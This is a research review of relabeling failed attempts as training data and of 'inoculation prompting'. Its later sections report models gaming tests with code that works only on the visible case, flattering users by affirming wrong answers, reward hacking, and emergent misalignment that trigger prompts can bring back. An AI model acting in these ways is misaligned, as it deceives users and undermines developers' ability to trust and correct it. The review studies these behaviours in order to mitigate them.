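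The comparison in CAST doesn't separate the effect of relabeling from that of narrow data. The counterfactual examples added more tasks per scene, but also movements that a policy had generated in response to a command. Either change could explain the improvement, although the argument about order favours the added tasks.

A better experiment would start with robots in several kitchens, each carrying out instructions chosen at random. A relabeler who hadn't seen those instructions would write new ones from the recordings. Researchers could train one model on the original instructions and another on the new ones. They would repeat the comparison with an equally large dataset with only one task per kitchen, and test all four models on requests left out of both datasets.

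If narrow data cause the problem, both models trained on one task per kitchen should ignore counterfactual instructions, and both models trained on varied tasks should respond to them. If relabeling causes it, the model trained on rewritten instructions should do worse than the one trained on the originals, even with varied tasks. Researchers would need to analyse failed attempts separately, because the rewritten instruction describes the movements in those attempts and the original doesn't.

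## Does relabeling a model's failed attempts help it do what was first asked?

If a robot is asked for a cup but brings a plate, relabeling the recording as "bring the plate" can teach it to fetch plates, but its owner still wants the cup. Researchers have tested several relabeling methods by training models on their relabeled failures and then giving them requests of the original kind. The models usually do better with relabeling than without it. The reason is less clear, because most of these methods also keep the failures under their original instructions or give the model extra examples, and either could help on its own.

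### Learning to describe a failure

In hindsight experience replay, the new goal can be the position that the robot reached. A written instruction is harder to produce because it requires putting the outcome into words. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to do this, using only the agent's own successes as examples.

The agent moves around a small simulated room with ten objects and receives requests such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". It earns a reward only if it picks up an object that fits the request, and picking up a wrong one ends the attempt. Whenever it succeeds, the final scene and the request become a training pair for the instruction writer. After 1,000 successes, the writer also starts labeling failed attempts. If the agent picked up a large dark key, the writer should produce a request for a large dark key. The attempt is then stored in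 memory as a success at that request, alongside the original failure.

Without relabeling, a deep Q-network succeeded about 10% of the time after 5 million steps. When a program wrote a correct description of every failure, the same algorithm soon reached 40%. It did nearly as well when a learned model wrote the descriptions.

About a fifth of the learned writer's requests were right when relabeling began, and 78% were right at the end. Cideron and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by making the program replace each attribute with a wrong one at a fixed rate. When that rate was 50%, only about 6% of the requests were entirely right, but the agents still did 80% as well as those trained with perfect requests.

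Random errors like these partly cancel out. If there were six colours and the wrong ones came up equally often, a blue ball would still be labelled "blue" five times as often as "green". The library in the earlier example did badly with far fewer errors because prose was nine times as common as verse. A language model that writes instructions may also repeat the same mistake, and repeated mistakes don't cancel out.

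Cideron and colleagues note that the writer can't produce requests such as "Do not pick the red ball" and can't learn until the agent has succeeded a few times. They also trained an agent without relabeling, giving it a quarter of the reward for each attribute it got right, and it reached 40% too. Relabeling may therefore help in this task mainly by giving the agent more frequent feedback.

### "Generate a wrong answer to this problem"

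*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies relabeling to a language model. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, alternates between two phases. In the first, the model receives reasoning problems with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and samples varied answers. In the second, a script compares each answer with the known solution. Wrong answers get the instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", and the model trains by imitation on all the pairs of instructions and answers. The new instruction describes only whether the answer is right, so the trained model resembles a return-conditioned model with two possible returns.

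A model trained this way might give the same output whatever the instruction. To discourage this, the method adds a contrastive loss. For the output *o<sub>i</sub>* of pair *i* in a batch, this loss is

−log [ P(*o<sub>i</sub>* | pair *i*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*o<sub>i</sub>* | pair *k*) ]

where P(*o<sub>i</sub>* | pair *k*) is the probability of that output given the question and instruction of pair *k*. Suppose the batch has two pairs, and an output has a probability of 0.4 under both. The loss is then 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the probability under the other pair drops to 0.1. However, the pairs in a batch usually have different questions as well as different instructions. A model can therefore lower this loss by matching answers to questions, without learning to distinguish "correct" from "wrong".

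The researchers tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks from a collection called BigBench, with FLAN-T5-large, a small model that Google had already trained on instructions. These are averages of the published results for the 12 tasks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers | 35% |
| Imitation of the model's correct answers only | 56% |
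| Hindsight Instruction Relabeling | 68% |
| Finetuning on the known solutions | 64% |

Relabeling the failures beat discarding them by about 11 points. About three quarters of this gain came from three tasks: two versions of a puzzle about people swapping objects and a test of recognising shapes. The average gain on the other nine was four points. Chain of Hindsight, a similar method from the same year, also trains on both good and bad answers, but puts them in a single example with phrases that mark which is which.

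It is not obvious why wrong answers should help. By the earlier formula, a perfect imitator asked for a correct answer gives each answer in proportion to its share of the correct ones. Adding wrong answers under a different instruction doesn't change those shares, so it would do no better than if it were trained on the correct answers alone.

The gain must therefore come from how a real network learns from limited data. For example, a wrong answer to a seven-option question rules out one option, and the contrastive loss might help the model use that information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed several other parts of the method one at a time, but not this loss. Removing label smoothing, a routine training setting, cut accuracy on one task from 92% to 23%, so the results depend heavily on details unrelated to relabeling.

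### Deleting the constraints that an answer broke

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) turns failed answers into examples of following requests that someone might actually make. Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay, works on requests with several constraints. A program checks constraints such as length, and a language model judges others, such as style. The method then deletes from the request any constraints the answer broke.

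Suppose a user asks for a description of a lighthouse that has two sentences, mentions fog and contains no commas. The model writes: "A lighthouse stands on the rocks. In fog, its lamp warns ships." This has two sentences and mentions fog, but it also has a comma. It produces two training examples:

| Instruction | Reward for this answer |
|---|---|
| Describe a lighthouse in two sentences, mention fog and use no commas | 0 |
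| Describe a lighthouse in two sentences and mention fog | 1 |

Training makes the answer less probable under the first instruction and more probable under the second. Making the answer more or less probable regardless of the instruction would help with one example and hurt with the other. To improve on both, the model has to respond to the words "use no commas".

Zhang, Yao and colleagues show, in a simplified derivation, that the training objective includes the term

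α × π(answer | shortened instruction) − β × π(answer | original instruction)

where α and β are positive. They call this an instruction-level preference, because it compares two instructions for one answer. Standard reinforcement learning compares two answers to one instruction. Like the counterfactual examples in CAST, it gives the model a reason to read the instruction. Pham and colleagues got a similar contrast by corrupting instructions, but here the mismatches are the model's own mistakes.

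Keeping the failed answer also helps because ordinary relabeling rarely produces prohibitions. In this method, users supply the prohibition, and the failed answer is an example of breaking it. But the pair doesn't include a good description without commas, so the model still has to find one by trying.

A simpler way to learn from partial successes is to reward each answer by the share of constraints it meets. The lighthouse answer and an answer with three sentences and no commas would then both get two thirds, so the reward wouldn't distinguish their mistakes.

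For each request, the model writes six answers, and the method replays two of the failures. Early in training, it favours failures where the model was uncertain about its wording, to add variety. Later, it gives more weight to failures that met most of the constraints. The training set had about 17,000 requests, each with at least five constraints.

The table gives average scores on seven tests of instruction following. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in the request, so these scores measure whether the model did what users originally asked.

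| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Reward only for meeting every constraint | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Replay of randomly chosen failures | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Replay with the method's own selection | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

The second row shows the same kind of reinforcement learning without replay. Adding replay improved the result by three to four points, a smaller gain than reinforcement learning produced by itself. More than half of replay's benefit remained when the researchers picked the failures at random, so careful selection matters less than replay itself.

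The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judged style and similar constraints in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning what this judge accepts. But replay also helped on IFEval and IFBench, where programs check the constraints. On IFBench, which tests whether models can follow unfamiliar kinds of constraint, replay raised Qwen3 4B's score from 34.1 to 40.5.

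### When the relabeler misreads the record

A program can reliably count commas, but it is harder to establish what an agent achieved during a long visit to a website, and training on a wrong description can teach the model the wrong behavior. Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts by GPT-3.5 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and first discarded those with serious reasoning errors. GPT-4o mini then wrote new requests for the rest and Qwen2.5 72B checked them, which left 2,144 relabeled attempts.

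Three people who didn't know the original requests checked samples of the relabeled attempts. The table shows how often they found that an attempt did not satisfy its new request.

| Check on the new request | Share of accepted pairs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% |
| The relabeler's own confidence | 5.9% |
| A second judgement from the same model | 4.4% |
| A judgement from a different model | 2.9% |

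The last figure is based on four errors in 137 pairs, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The checks also discarded usable data, since more than a third of the pairs they rejected were valid.

One of the two examples that Ding presents as good relabeling looks like an error that both models missed. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the user wanted a list of open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues and selected the eight with recent updates. It then answered that there were eight open issues and that none were stale. By these numbers, the other three were stale, and the agent should have listed them.

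The relabeler changed the request to one for a list of all open issues, with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the pair because the agent had seen all 11 issues, but the agent's final answer mentioned only eight. A model trained on this pair would learn to leave three out. To catch such errors, a checker has to compare the new request with both what the agent saw and the answer the user would receive.

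Despite such errors, training on relabeled failures helped. When Qwen2.5 7B trained only on 500 successful attempts, it completed 17.8% of the 200 test tasks. Adding the relabeled failures raised this to 26.5%. On ToolBench, which tests the use of software tools, adding them raised the score from 61.2% to 72.6%. Three other models also improved, by 7.6 to 10.7 points across the two tests.

### Actions taken under a different instruction

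Xu and colleagues relabel failures during reinforcement learning, while the robot is still practising. They build on group relative policy optimization, which has the robot attempt the same instruction several times and compares the results:

score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the spread of the group's rewards

If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward and the robot learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, relabels one failed attempt and then grades the whole group against the new instruction. If two of eight attempts put the tape in the bowl, those two get a positive score for "put the tape in the bowl" and the other six get a negative one, so the relabeled data contain failures as well as successes.

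This creates a statistical problem, because the robot took those actions while following a different instruction. Some of them would have been more or less likely under the new one. The standard correction gives each action a weight of

P(action | situation, new instruction) / P(action | situation, original instruction)

and multiplies it by the weights of all the earlier actions in the attempt. In Xu and colleagues' data, a typical single weight was 0.94, which is close to 1. But multiplying 0.94 by itself 400 times gives about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. The typical product in their data was even smaller, and a tenth of the products held 69% of the total weight, so a few actions would have dominated the training.

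They therefore use only the weight of the current action. This introduces a bias because it ignores how the new instruction would have changed the earlier actions. In their tests, however, the exact correction did worse than training without relabeling.

On simulated tasks with new requests in familiar scenes, training with relabeling took six rounds to reach a level that took about 30 rounds without it. The physical robot that rose from 0% to 56% on its original task with relabeling reached only 22% without it, given the same number of attempts. On that task, the robot had often grabbed the tape whatever the instruction, and relabeling turned these mistakes into examples of which object the word "tape" refers to.

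The relabeler can report that nothing of interest happened and, when grading attempts, can also mark a grade as unsure. Removing either option slowed learning. A much smaller relabeler kept most of the benefit.

### What carries the gain?

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the new instructions themselves matter. A simulated robot that never succeeded at "close the microwave" learned to do it 94% of the time with relabeling. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among the groups of attempts but left the movements and rewards unchanged, success fell to zero. Extra training data and more varied rewards can't explain the gain, since the shuffled version had both.

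Three other variants each did only slightly better than ordinary training: random rewards, new wordings of the original instruction with the original rewards, and new rewards with the original instruction.

Ding's experiments attribute less of the gain to the instructions. These are Qwen2.5 7B's results on the 200 web tasks:

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original requests | 13.9% |
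| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabeling with fitting requests, imitation only | 24.0% |
| The full method | 26.5% |

Even training on failures paired with their original requests raised the score from 8.2% to 13.9%, although none of them showed the model doing what the user asked. The model presumably learned how to operate the websites, much as response tuning teaches a model what answers look like. Pairing the recordings with random requests also worked slightly better than training on successes alone. Requests that fit the recordings added at least another 3.6 points, so matching instructions help here, although the recordings are useful without them.

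The full method gains its last 2.5 points from an added loss that makes each recorded attempt more probable under its new request than under the original request it failed. This is the same comparison as in the lighthouse example, and Ding's test is the only one here that removes it. But 2.5 points on 200 tasks is five tasks, and a different set of tasks could have given a noticeably different result.

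Zhang, Yao and colleagues did not test their method without the retained failures, so we can't tell from their results how much the instruction-level preference contributes. Extra data probably doesn't explain the results, because under their published settings each request yields eight training examples with or without replay, and with replay only six of the answers are new.

The retained failures can't have started the microwave robot's learning. The robot failed every attempt at first, so all the attempts in a group had the same reward under the original instruction and contributed nothing under it. The comparisons that helped were between attempts that satisfied the new instruction and attempts that didn't.

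*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) uses relabeling without training the model. A language model reads records of an agent's attempts and writes notes on how to do common tasks, such as exporting a document. The agent looks up relevant notes when it works on a new task. For failed attempts, a language model invents a task that the agent's behaviour would have satisfied. The agent then attempts the invented task, and the notes draw on this new attempt.

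In the second attempt, the agent acts after receiving the instruction, as it does with real users. It succeeds on only about half of these invented tasks, even though each was meant to fit what it had just done. Some tasks may be badly written, and some of the original results may have been lucky. A method that skipped the second attempt would have counted every task as a success.

With relabeling, the score rose from 56.8 to 61.7 on a test of operating computer programs, from 59.1 to 62.5 on customer service, and from 46.8 to 48.5 on spreadsheets. But relabeling also gave the note-writer more attempts to read, and Kirtania and colleagues did not compare it with the same number of extra attempts at the original tasks. Ding's comparison has a similar gap, because it does not include a model trained on 2,144 additional successes, which would be harder to collect but might work better.

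### Do easier tasks pull a model away from the hard one?

Relabeled requests are usually easier than the originals, since the model has already done what they describe. Suppose a model avoids commas in only two of 100 answers to requests that prohibit them. If it trained only on relabeled pairs, the prohibition would appear in two examples and the other 98 requests wouldn't mention commas, so the model would get almost no practice with the hard request. Keeping the original requests would leave the prohibition in all 100 examples.

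Discarding the original instructions can also make a model worse than it was, as the averaging step showed earlier. Xu and colleagues adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to their simulated robots, training them to imitate relabeled attempts with a contrastive loss and no reward for the original task. After 20 rounds of training, the robots succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. Xu and colleagues had a competing method and were adapting one developed for language models, so someone else might get better results with it, but the gap is very large.

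Too much relabeling can hurt even when training keeps the original reward. In Xu and colleagues' tests, relabeling every group of attempts worked worse than relabeling only those with an average reward below 0.8. They suggest that the extra examples diluted what the robot learned from the original task. Relabeling only the groups where nearly every attempt failed also worked worse, because it left out useful failures in other groups.

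The microwave task was a good test of whether relabeling pulls a robot toward easier tasks, and no such pull appeared. When told to close the microwave, the robot tended to reach for a mug instead of the door. Relabeling could have strengthened this habit, because some of the new instructions, such as "Put the mug inside the microwave", rewarded the robot for handling the mug. Instead, the robot learned to handle the mug under that instruction but stopped reaching for it when told to close the microwave, and its success at closing the microwave rose from 0% to 94%.

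Kirtania and colleagues found mixed results when the agent retried the tasks that produced the failures. On these training tasks, notes that included relabeled attempts raised accuracy from 78% to 84% for computer programs, but lowered it from 78% to 73% for customer service and from 83% to 77% for spreadsheets. These differences are uncertain because each set had only 20 or 30 training tasks. They could mean that relabeling makes the notes more general and less useful for the tasks the agent first failed.

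Relabeling also can't teach a skill that none of the attempts show. Ding's method added about ten points on tasks where the agent had stopped early or missed one condition, but only two where a tool had crashed and left little to learn from. Ding also repeated the method with new failures from the improved model. Success on the original kind of task rose from 26.5% to 27.9% in the second round and 28.2% in the third, while the share of failures that the method could relabel fell from 71.5% to 66%.

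## What do models learn when instructions are rewritten to request faults in the outputs?

A set of programming solutions can teach a model to write Python and also to cheat. Suppose each problem comes with one test case, and each solution simply returns the expected answer to that test. The code passes the test but fails on other inputs. A developer could relabel the solutions by adding a sentence to each problem, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", so that every solution does what its instruction requests.

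Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. Unlike the methods described so far, it trains the model on a request that the developer doesn't plan to make later. After training, the developer leaves out the sentence asking for cheating. The developer hopes the model has learned Python from the solutions but linked the cheating to the request, so that it will write proper code without that sentence.

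Imitation alone doesn't settle whether this happens. It teaches a model what to do after instructions like those in the data, and here they all ask for cheating. As with the robot that saw only one task per kitchen, the request never varies, so the model gains nothing in training by reading it. At least three kinds of model would fit the data equally well, and they differ only when the instruction changes:

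| What the model learned | No request | A request to cheat, in new words | A request not to cheat, in familiar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheat | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |
| Cheat when asked | Doesn't cheat | Cheats | Doesn't cheat |
| Cheat when the familiar words appear | Doesn't cheat | Doesn't cheat | Cheats |

Only the second model follows instructions. The third responds to the presence of certain words and not to their meaning.

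### The first experiments

Two groups tested the same idea and published their results in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) finetuned small models on four datasets that each combined a useful skill with a fault.

| Skill | Fault in the outputs | Effect of requesting the fault in training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | Code that works only on the visible test | Less cheating; with two of four requests, the model did better than before training |
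| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | The best request restored most of the accuracy lost to the fault |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user's answer | Less agreement with wrong answers, for most requests that called the user's answer correct |
| Writing persuasive Reddit replies | Insults | Less harassment, for four of five requests |

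A simpler approach is to train on the original instructions and add a warning at test time, for example that the user might be wrong. Rewriting the training instructions to request the fault usually worked better.

Wichers and colleagues also tried adding unrelated instructions in training, such as "Do not write any code in C#". These worked much worse than requests for the fault, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing. Small changes in wording also mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

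*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

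Tan and colleagues also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Training with the one-sentence prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this spread for three datasets. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

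*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong request lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Requests for the trait again worked better than placebo prompts.

### Why would asking for a fault keep it away?

Tan and colleagues suggest that requesting a fault makes it less surprising to the model. Suppose a model would cheat 1% of the time on a plain instruction and 80% of the time when asked to. The surprise of a cheating solution, measured as −log₂ of its probability, is 6.6 bits in the first case and 0.3 bits in the second. Training on cheating solutions with plain instructions therefore puts strong pressure on the model to cheat more. Adding the request makes that pressure much weaker, but the model still has to learn whatever the request doesn't specify, such as correct Python syntax.

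If this is right, the requests that best draw out the fault before training should also best protect the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 for how strongly a request drew out the fault and how well it protected the model, in four of the five cases they tested. The exception was a version of Qwen 2 that hadn't learned to follow instructions. None of the requests made it cheat before training, yet they still protected it, so surprise may be only part of the explanation.

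An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea that the prompt's meaning matters. They first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob". This reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as training with a prompt that asked for Spanish directly. The words "You are Bob" were connected to Spanish only through the earlier training. The same experiment with Alice, a character who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

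*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) points out that a model has nothing left to learn if it already produces the training outputs in response to the request. Training then doesn't spread the fault to other prompts, but it also doesn't teach the model the intended skill.

A request for faults can work even if it doesn't describe the outputs accurately, which makes this an odd kind of relabeling. One of Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it caused some emergent misalignment. Asking for a malicious assistant in the training instructions reduced that misalignment, although the answers weren't malicious. A curator who checked whether each output satisfied its instruction would have discarded these pairs.

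A member of the project behind *Inoculation prompting* draws a similar conclusion in an online discussion. The original theory was that training would stay consistent with obedience if the instructions matched the outputs. The commenter now thinks the method works by asking for worse behaviour than the data contains, so that training doesn't strengthen the tendency to cheat.

Asking for a fault that the outputs lack can make a model worse at following instructions, though. When Wichers and colleagues added requests for faults to data without those faults, the models learned their tasks about as well as before. But the model trained on the Reddit replies did worse on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints. The same procedure with the programming data did not lower IFEval scores.

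### "Never adopt any unexpected characters"

The method aims to produce a model that shows a fault only when asked, so a fault that returns on request isn't evidence against it. A developer may still dislike the result. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to produce the fault on request. A fault that returns when nobody has asked for it is a more serious problem for instruction following.

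Tan and colleagues found the first example. Their inoculated model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers again when prompted with "You write secure code". For the conference version of their paper, they changed "suppress" to "reduce" in the title's claim about what inoculation can do to traits.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such triggers systematically. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the answer format used for the 90 examples.

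The researchers then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial under the opposite prompt, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0% to 90% across models.

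This is how the third model in the opening table would behave. But the result depends on the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues instead asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona disappeared in every model and came back only with very similar requests.

Even a prompt with no obvious connection to the request can trigger misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code and inoculated against malice gave such answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

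Models may respond to a request's topic and overlook what it asks for. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which marked the unwanted behaviour with an invented token, provides some evidence for this. Prompts that negated the request often still produced the behaviour, and so did prompts that replaced the token with English synonyms, although the strength of the effect varied widely. The model seems to have learned something about meaning, but not enough to handle negation reliably. As an earlier section described, an imitator could make the same mistake with "don't mention caffeine". Training data that contain no negated requests can't teach a model that a word like "never" changes what is being asked.

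The wording of a prompt does not reliably predict whether it will bring a trait back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models against misalignment. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original request. The researchers then tried many other prompts and measured how similar each was to the request, both by comparing the texts and by comparing the model's internal state just before it answered.

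For misalignment in the smaller model, the internal measure had a rank correlation of 0.89 with trigger strength, and the text measure had one of 0.67. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, but they suggest developers can't find all the triggers by looking for prompts that resemble the request.

### Does any fixed sentence work?

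The first experiments found that unrelated prompts gave little protection. Riché and Warncke repeated seven of the setups from those papers and got less consistent results. In several, an irrelevant fact such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" noticeably reduced the unwanted trait, as long as the fact appeared in every training example and was absent from the test. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made the traits spread more.

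Riché and Warncke call the underlying process *conditionalization*, in which a model can link everything it learns to a constant feature of the training prompts, whatever that feature means. If this happens, a fixed request should also suppress the skills a developer wants to keep, and it did in most of their setups.

Further experiments replaced the fixed request with thousands of rewordings, which kept the meaning but removed the constant text. When a model was trained on playful answers in French with requests for playfulness, the rewordings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most other setups, however, the unwanted trait came back along with the wanted one. For a dataset of cheating on stated goals, the rewordings removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment.

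Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the requested trait, but that part of the measured benefit comes from the constant text. Their experiments can't show how large this part is, since it varied by setup and they ran each condition only once. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, part of the protection remained even when the test included the request, which is some evidence against the idea that the request only hides the trait.

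### Showing the model when not to do it

One remedy is to include examples in which nobody requests the fault and the output doesn't have it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call this *stratified inoculation prompting*. It works as follows:

1. Find a small set of outputs that have the wanted skill without the fault. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the data.
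2. Pair them with varied prompts that don't request the fault, including neutral sentences, irrelevant facts and explicit negations of the request.
3. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training examples.
4. Add the request for the fault to all the other examples.

The data now penalise a model for ignoring the request, as counterfactual instructions did for robots. Because a quarter of the examples are clean, a model that ignored the prompt could not determine whether the output should have the fault, which would add 0.81 bits per example to its loss.

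In six experiments with different models and traits, this method reduced the unwanted trait more than ordinary inoculation and, on average, kept more of the wanted one. The improvement also held for kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Repeating the clean examples wasn't enough to explain the improvement, because a model trained on exactly the same outputs, but with the request attached to all of them, did worse. Letting faulty outputs into the clean set during the first step did real damage, but missing some clean outputs had little effect.

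*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested the method on newer models. The table shows how often the models wrote code that worked only on the visible test.

| Training and prompt | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no request to cheat | 96.3% | 98.5% | 87.1% |
| Stratified training, no request to cheat | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
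| Stratified training, request to cheat | 75.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| No finetuning, request to cheat | 31.5% | 96.9% | 40.1% |

After stratified training, the models usually cheated when asked to and rarely cheated when not asked. This is close to the second model's pattern in the opening table. The models learned it from data in which the request varied with the output.

The method was less effective against sycophancy. When prompts didn't ask for agreement, Qwen affirmed users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time after ordinary training and 17.7% after stratified training, and OLMo's rate barely changed. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests this is because a model that stops agreeing with a wrong answer still has to reject it and give the right one, and ordinary inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

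Developers may want a model that doesn't misbehave even when asked to. Africa and Holmes therefore trained an invented token, which users can't type, to stand for the trait. They used the token in place of the English request and removed it before deployment. After Qwen trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 32% of the time with the stratified method and 0.1% with the token. The trait was still in the model, though, and attackers with access to the weights could recover part of it in Gemma and OLMo.

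### Inoculation without an instruction

An instruction can't elicit a fault that the model is unable or unwilling to show. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the request with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They train one adapter to produce the fault, then freeze it. With that adapter attached, they train a second one on data that contain both a desired skill and the fault. Because the first adapter already supplies the fault, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They discard the first adapter before deployment.

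In one experiment, the training answers were in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher, which the model couldn't use on request. With ordinary training on 50,000 examples, the model began to learn the cipher, and its decoded French scored above 0.20 for quality. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent this. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French.

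The adapters also worked in two other experiments where requests couldn't produce the trait. Across all nine experiments, they offered the best observed trade-offs between removing the fault and keeping the skill, but the results are too uncertain to say how much better they are. The simplest version also created fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. With Africa and Holmes's extreme-sports data, however, the adapter made the English request less effective in two of three models but erased the trait they wanted to keep.

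These results suggest that inoculation works only if something other than the weights being trained produces the fault. An instruction is one way to produce it, but inoculation can work without teaching the model anything about instructions.

### Use in production models

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported in 2025 that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement learning setup, and that the company had started using it to train Claude. Africa and Holmes, citing Anthropic's risk reports, add that the company used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

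The 75–90% reduction was in how far misbehaviour spread beyond the tasks on which the model had learned to cheat. It doesn't mean the model cheated less on those tasks. Riché, Tan and colleagues note that a request that permits cheating can even lead a model to try it more often during training. According to Africa and Holmes, a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found that inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) during reinforcement learning.

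In Anthropic's main experiments, the model received the request before it acted, so they didn't involve relabeling in the strict sense. The researchers also tested a version in which they added permission to cheat to finished attempts, then trained a model to imitate them. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this version did not prevent the misbehaviour from spreading, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The two versions differ in training method as well as in the order of request and output, since the main experiments used reinforcement learning and the later-permission version used imitation.

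Dubiński and colleagues used imitation to test two features of reinforcement learning separately. The first was training a model on its own outputs. They asked GPT-4.1 for wrong answers to trivia questions and finetuned it on those answers with the request included. When they repeated the request during testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a version trained on another model's wrong answers. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment. But training Qwen3 32B on its own outputs didn't help.

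The second feature was whether the training answers included written reasoning. When the prompt included the request, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with it. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer.

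Developers also have to decide how specific the request should be. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that general requests worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, but that in imitation training the best requests described the exact form of cheating. Developers can't write a request that specific unless they know in advance how the model will cheat.

### Describing the judge

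An instruction can also state how good the feedback on an output was. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with a description of its evaluator. After training, they ask the model to respond as if its evaluator were better than any in the data. This resembles asking a return-conditioned model for a return that no past attempt achieved.

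In their first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labeled with its slant. When they used the label "UNBIASED", the model treated opposing sides evenly in 64.8% of comparisons. A model trained without labels reached 49.8%, and one trained with shuffled labels reached 49.4%, so the match between label and article mattered. But the original model, before any of this training, reached 82.0% when asked to be unbiased. The labels therefore recovered slightly less than half of the even-handedness lost when the model trained on slanted articles without them.

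The second experiment used reinforcement learning on simple addition. A user proposed an answer, and Qwen2.5 7B judged whether it was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how easily the imagined evaluator could be swayed, and the label gave the number of points for accepting. If those numbers were evenly spread, honesty and flattery earned the same reward on average, so the rewards did little to push a model without labels toward either. With labels, the model could learn that honesty earned more when the evaluator was hard to sway.

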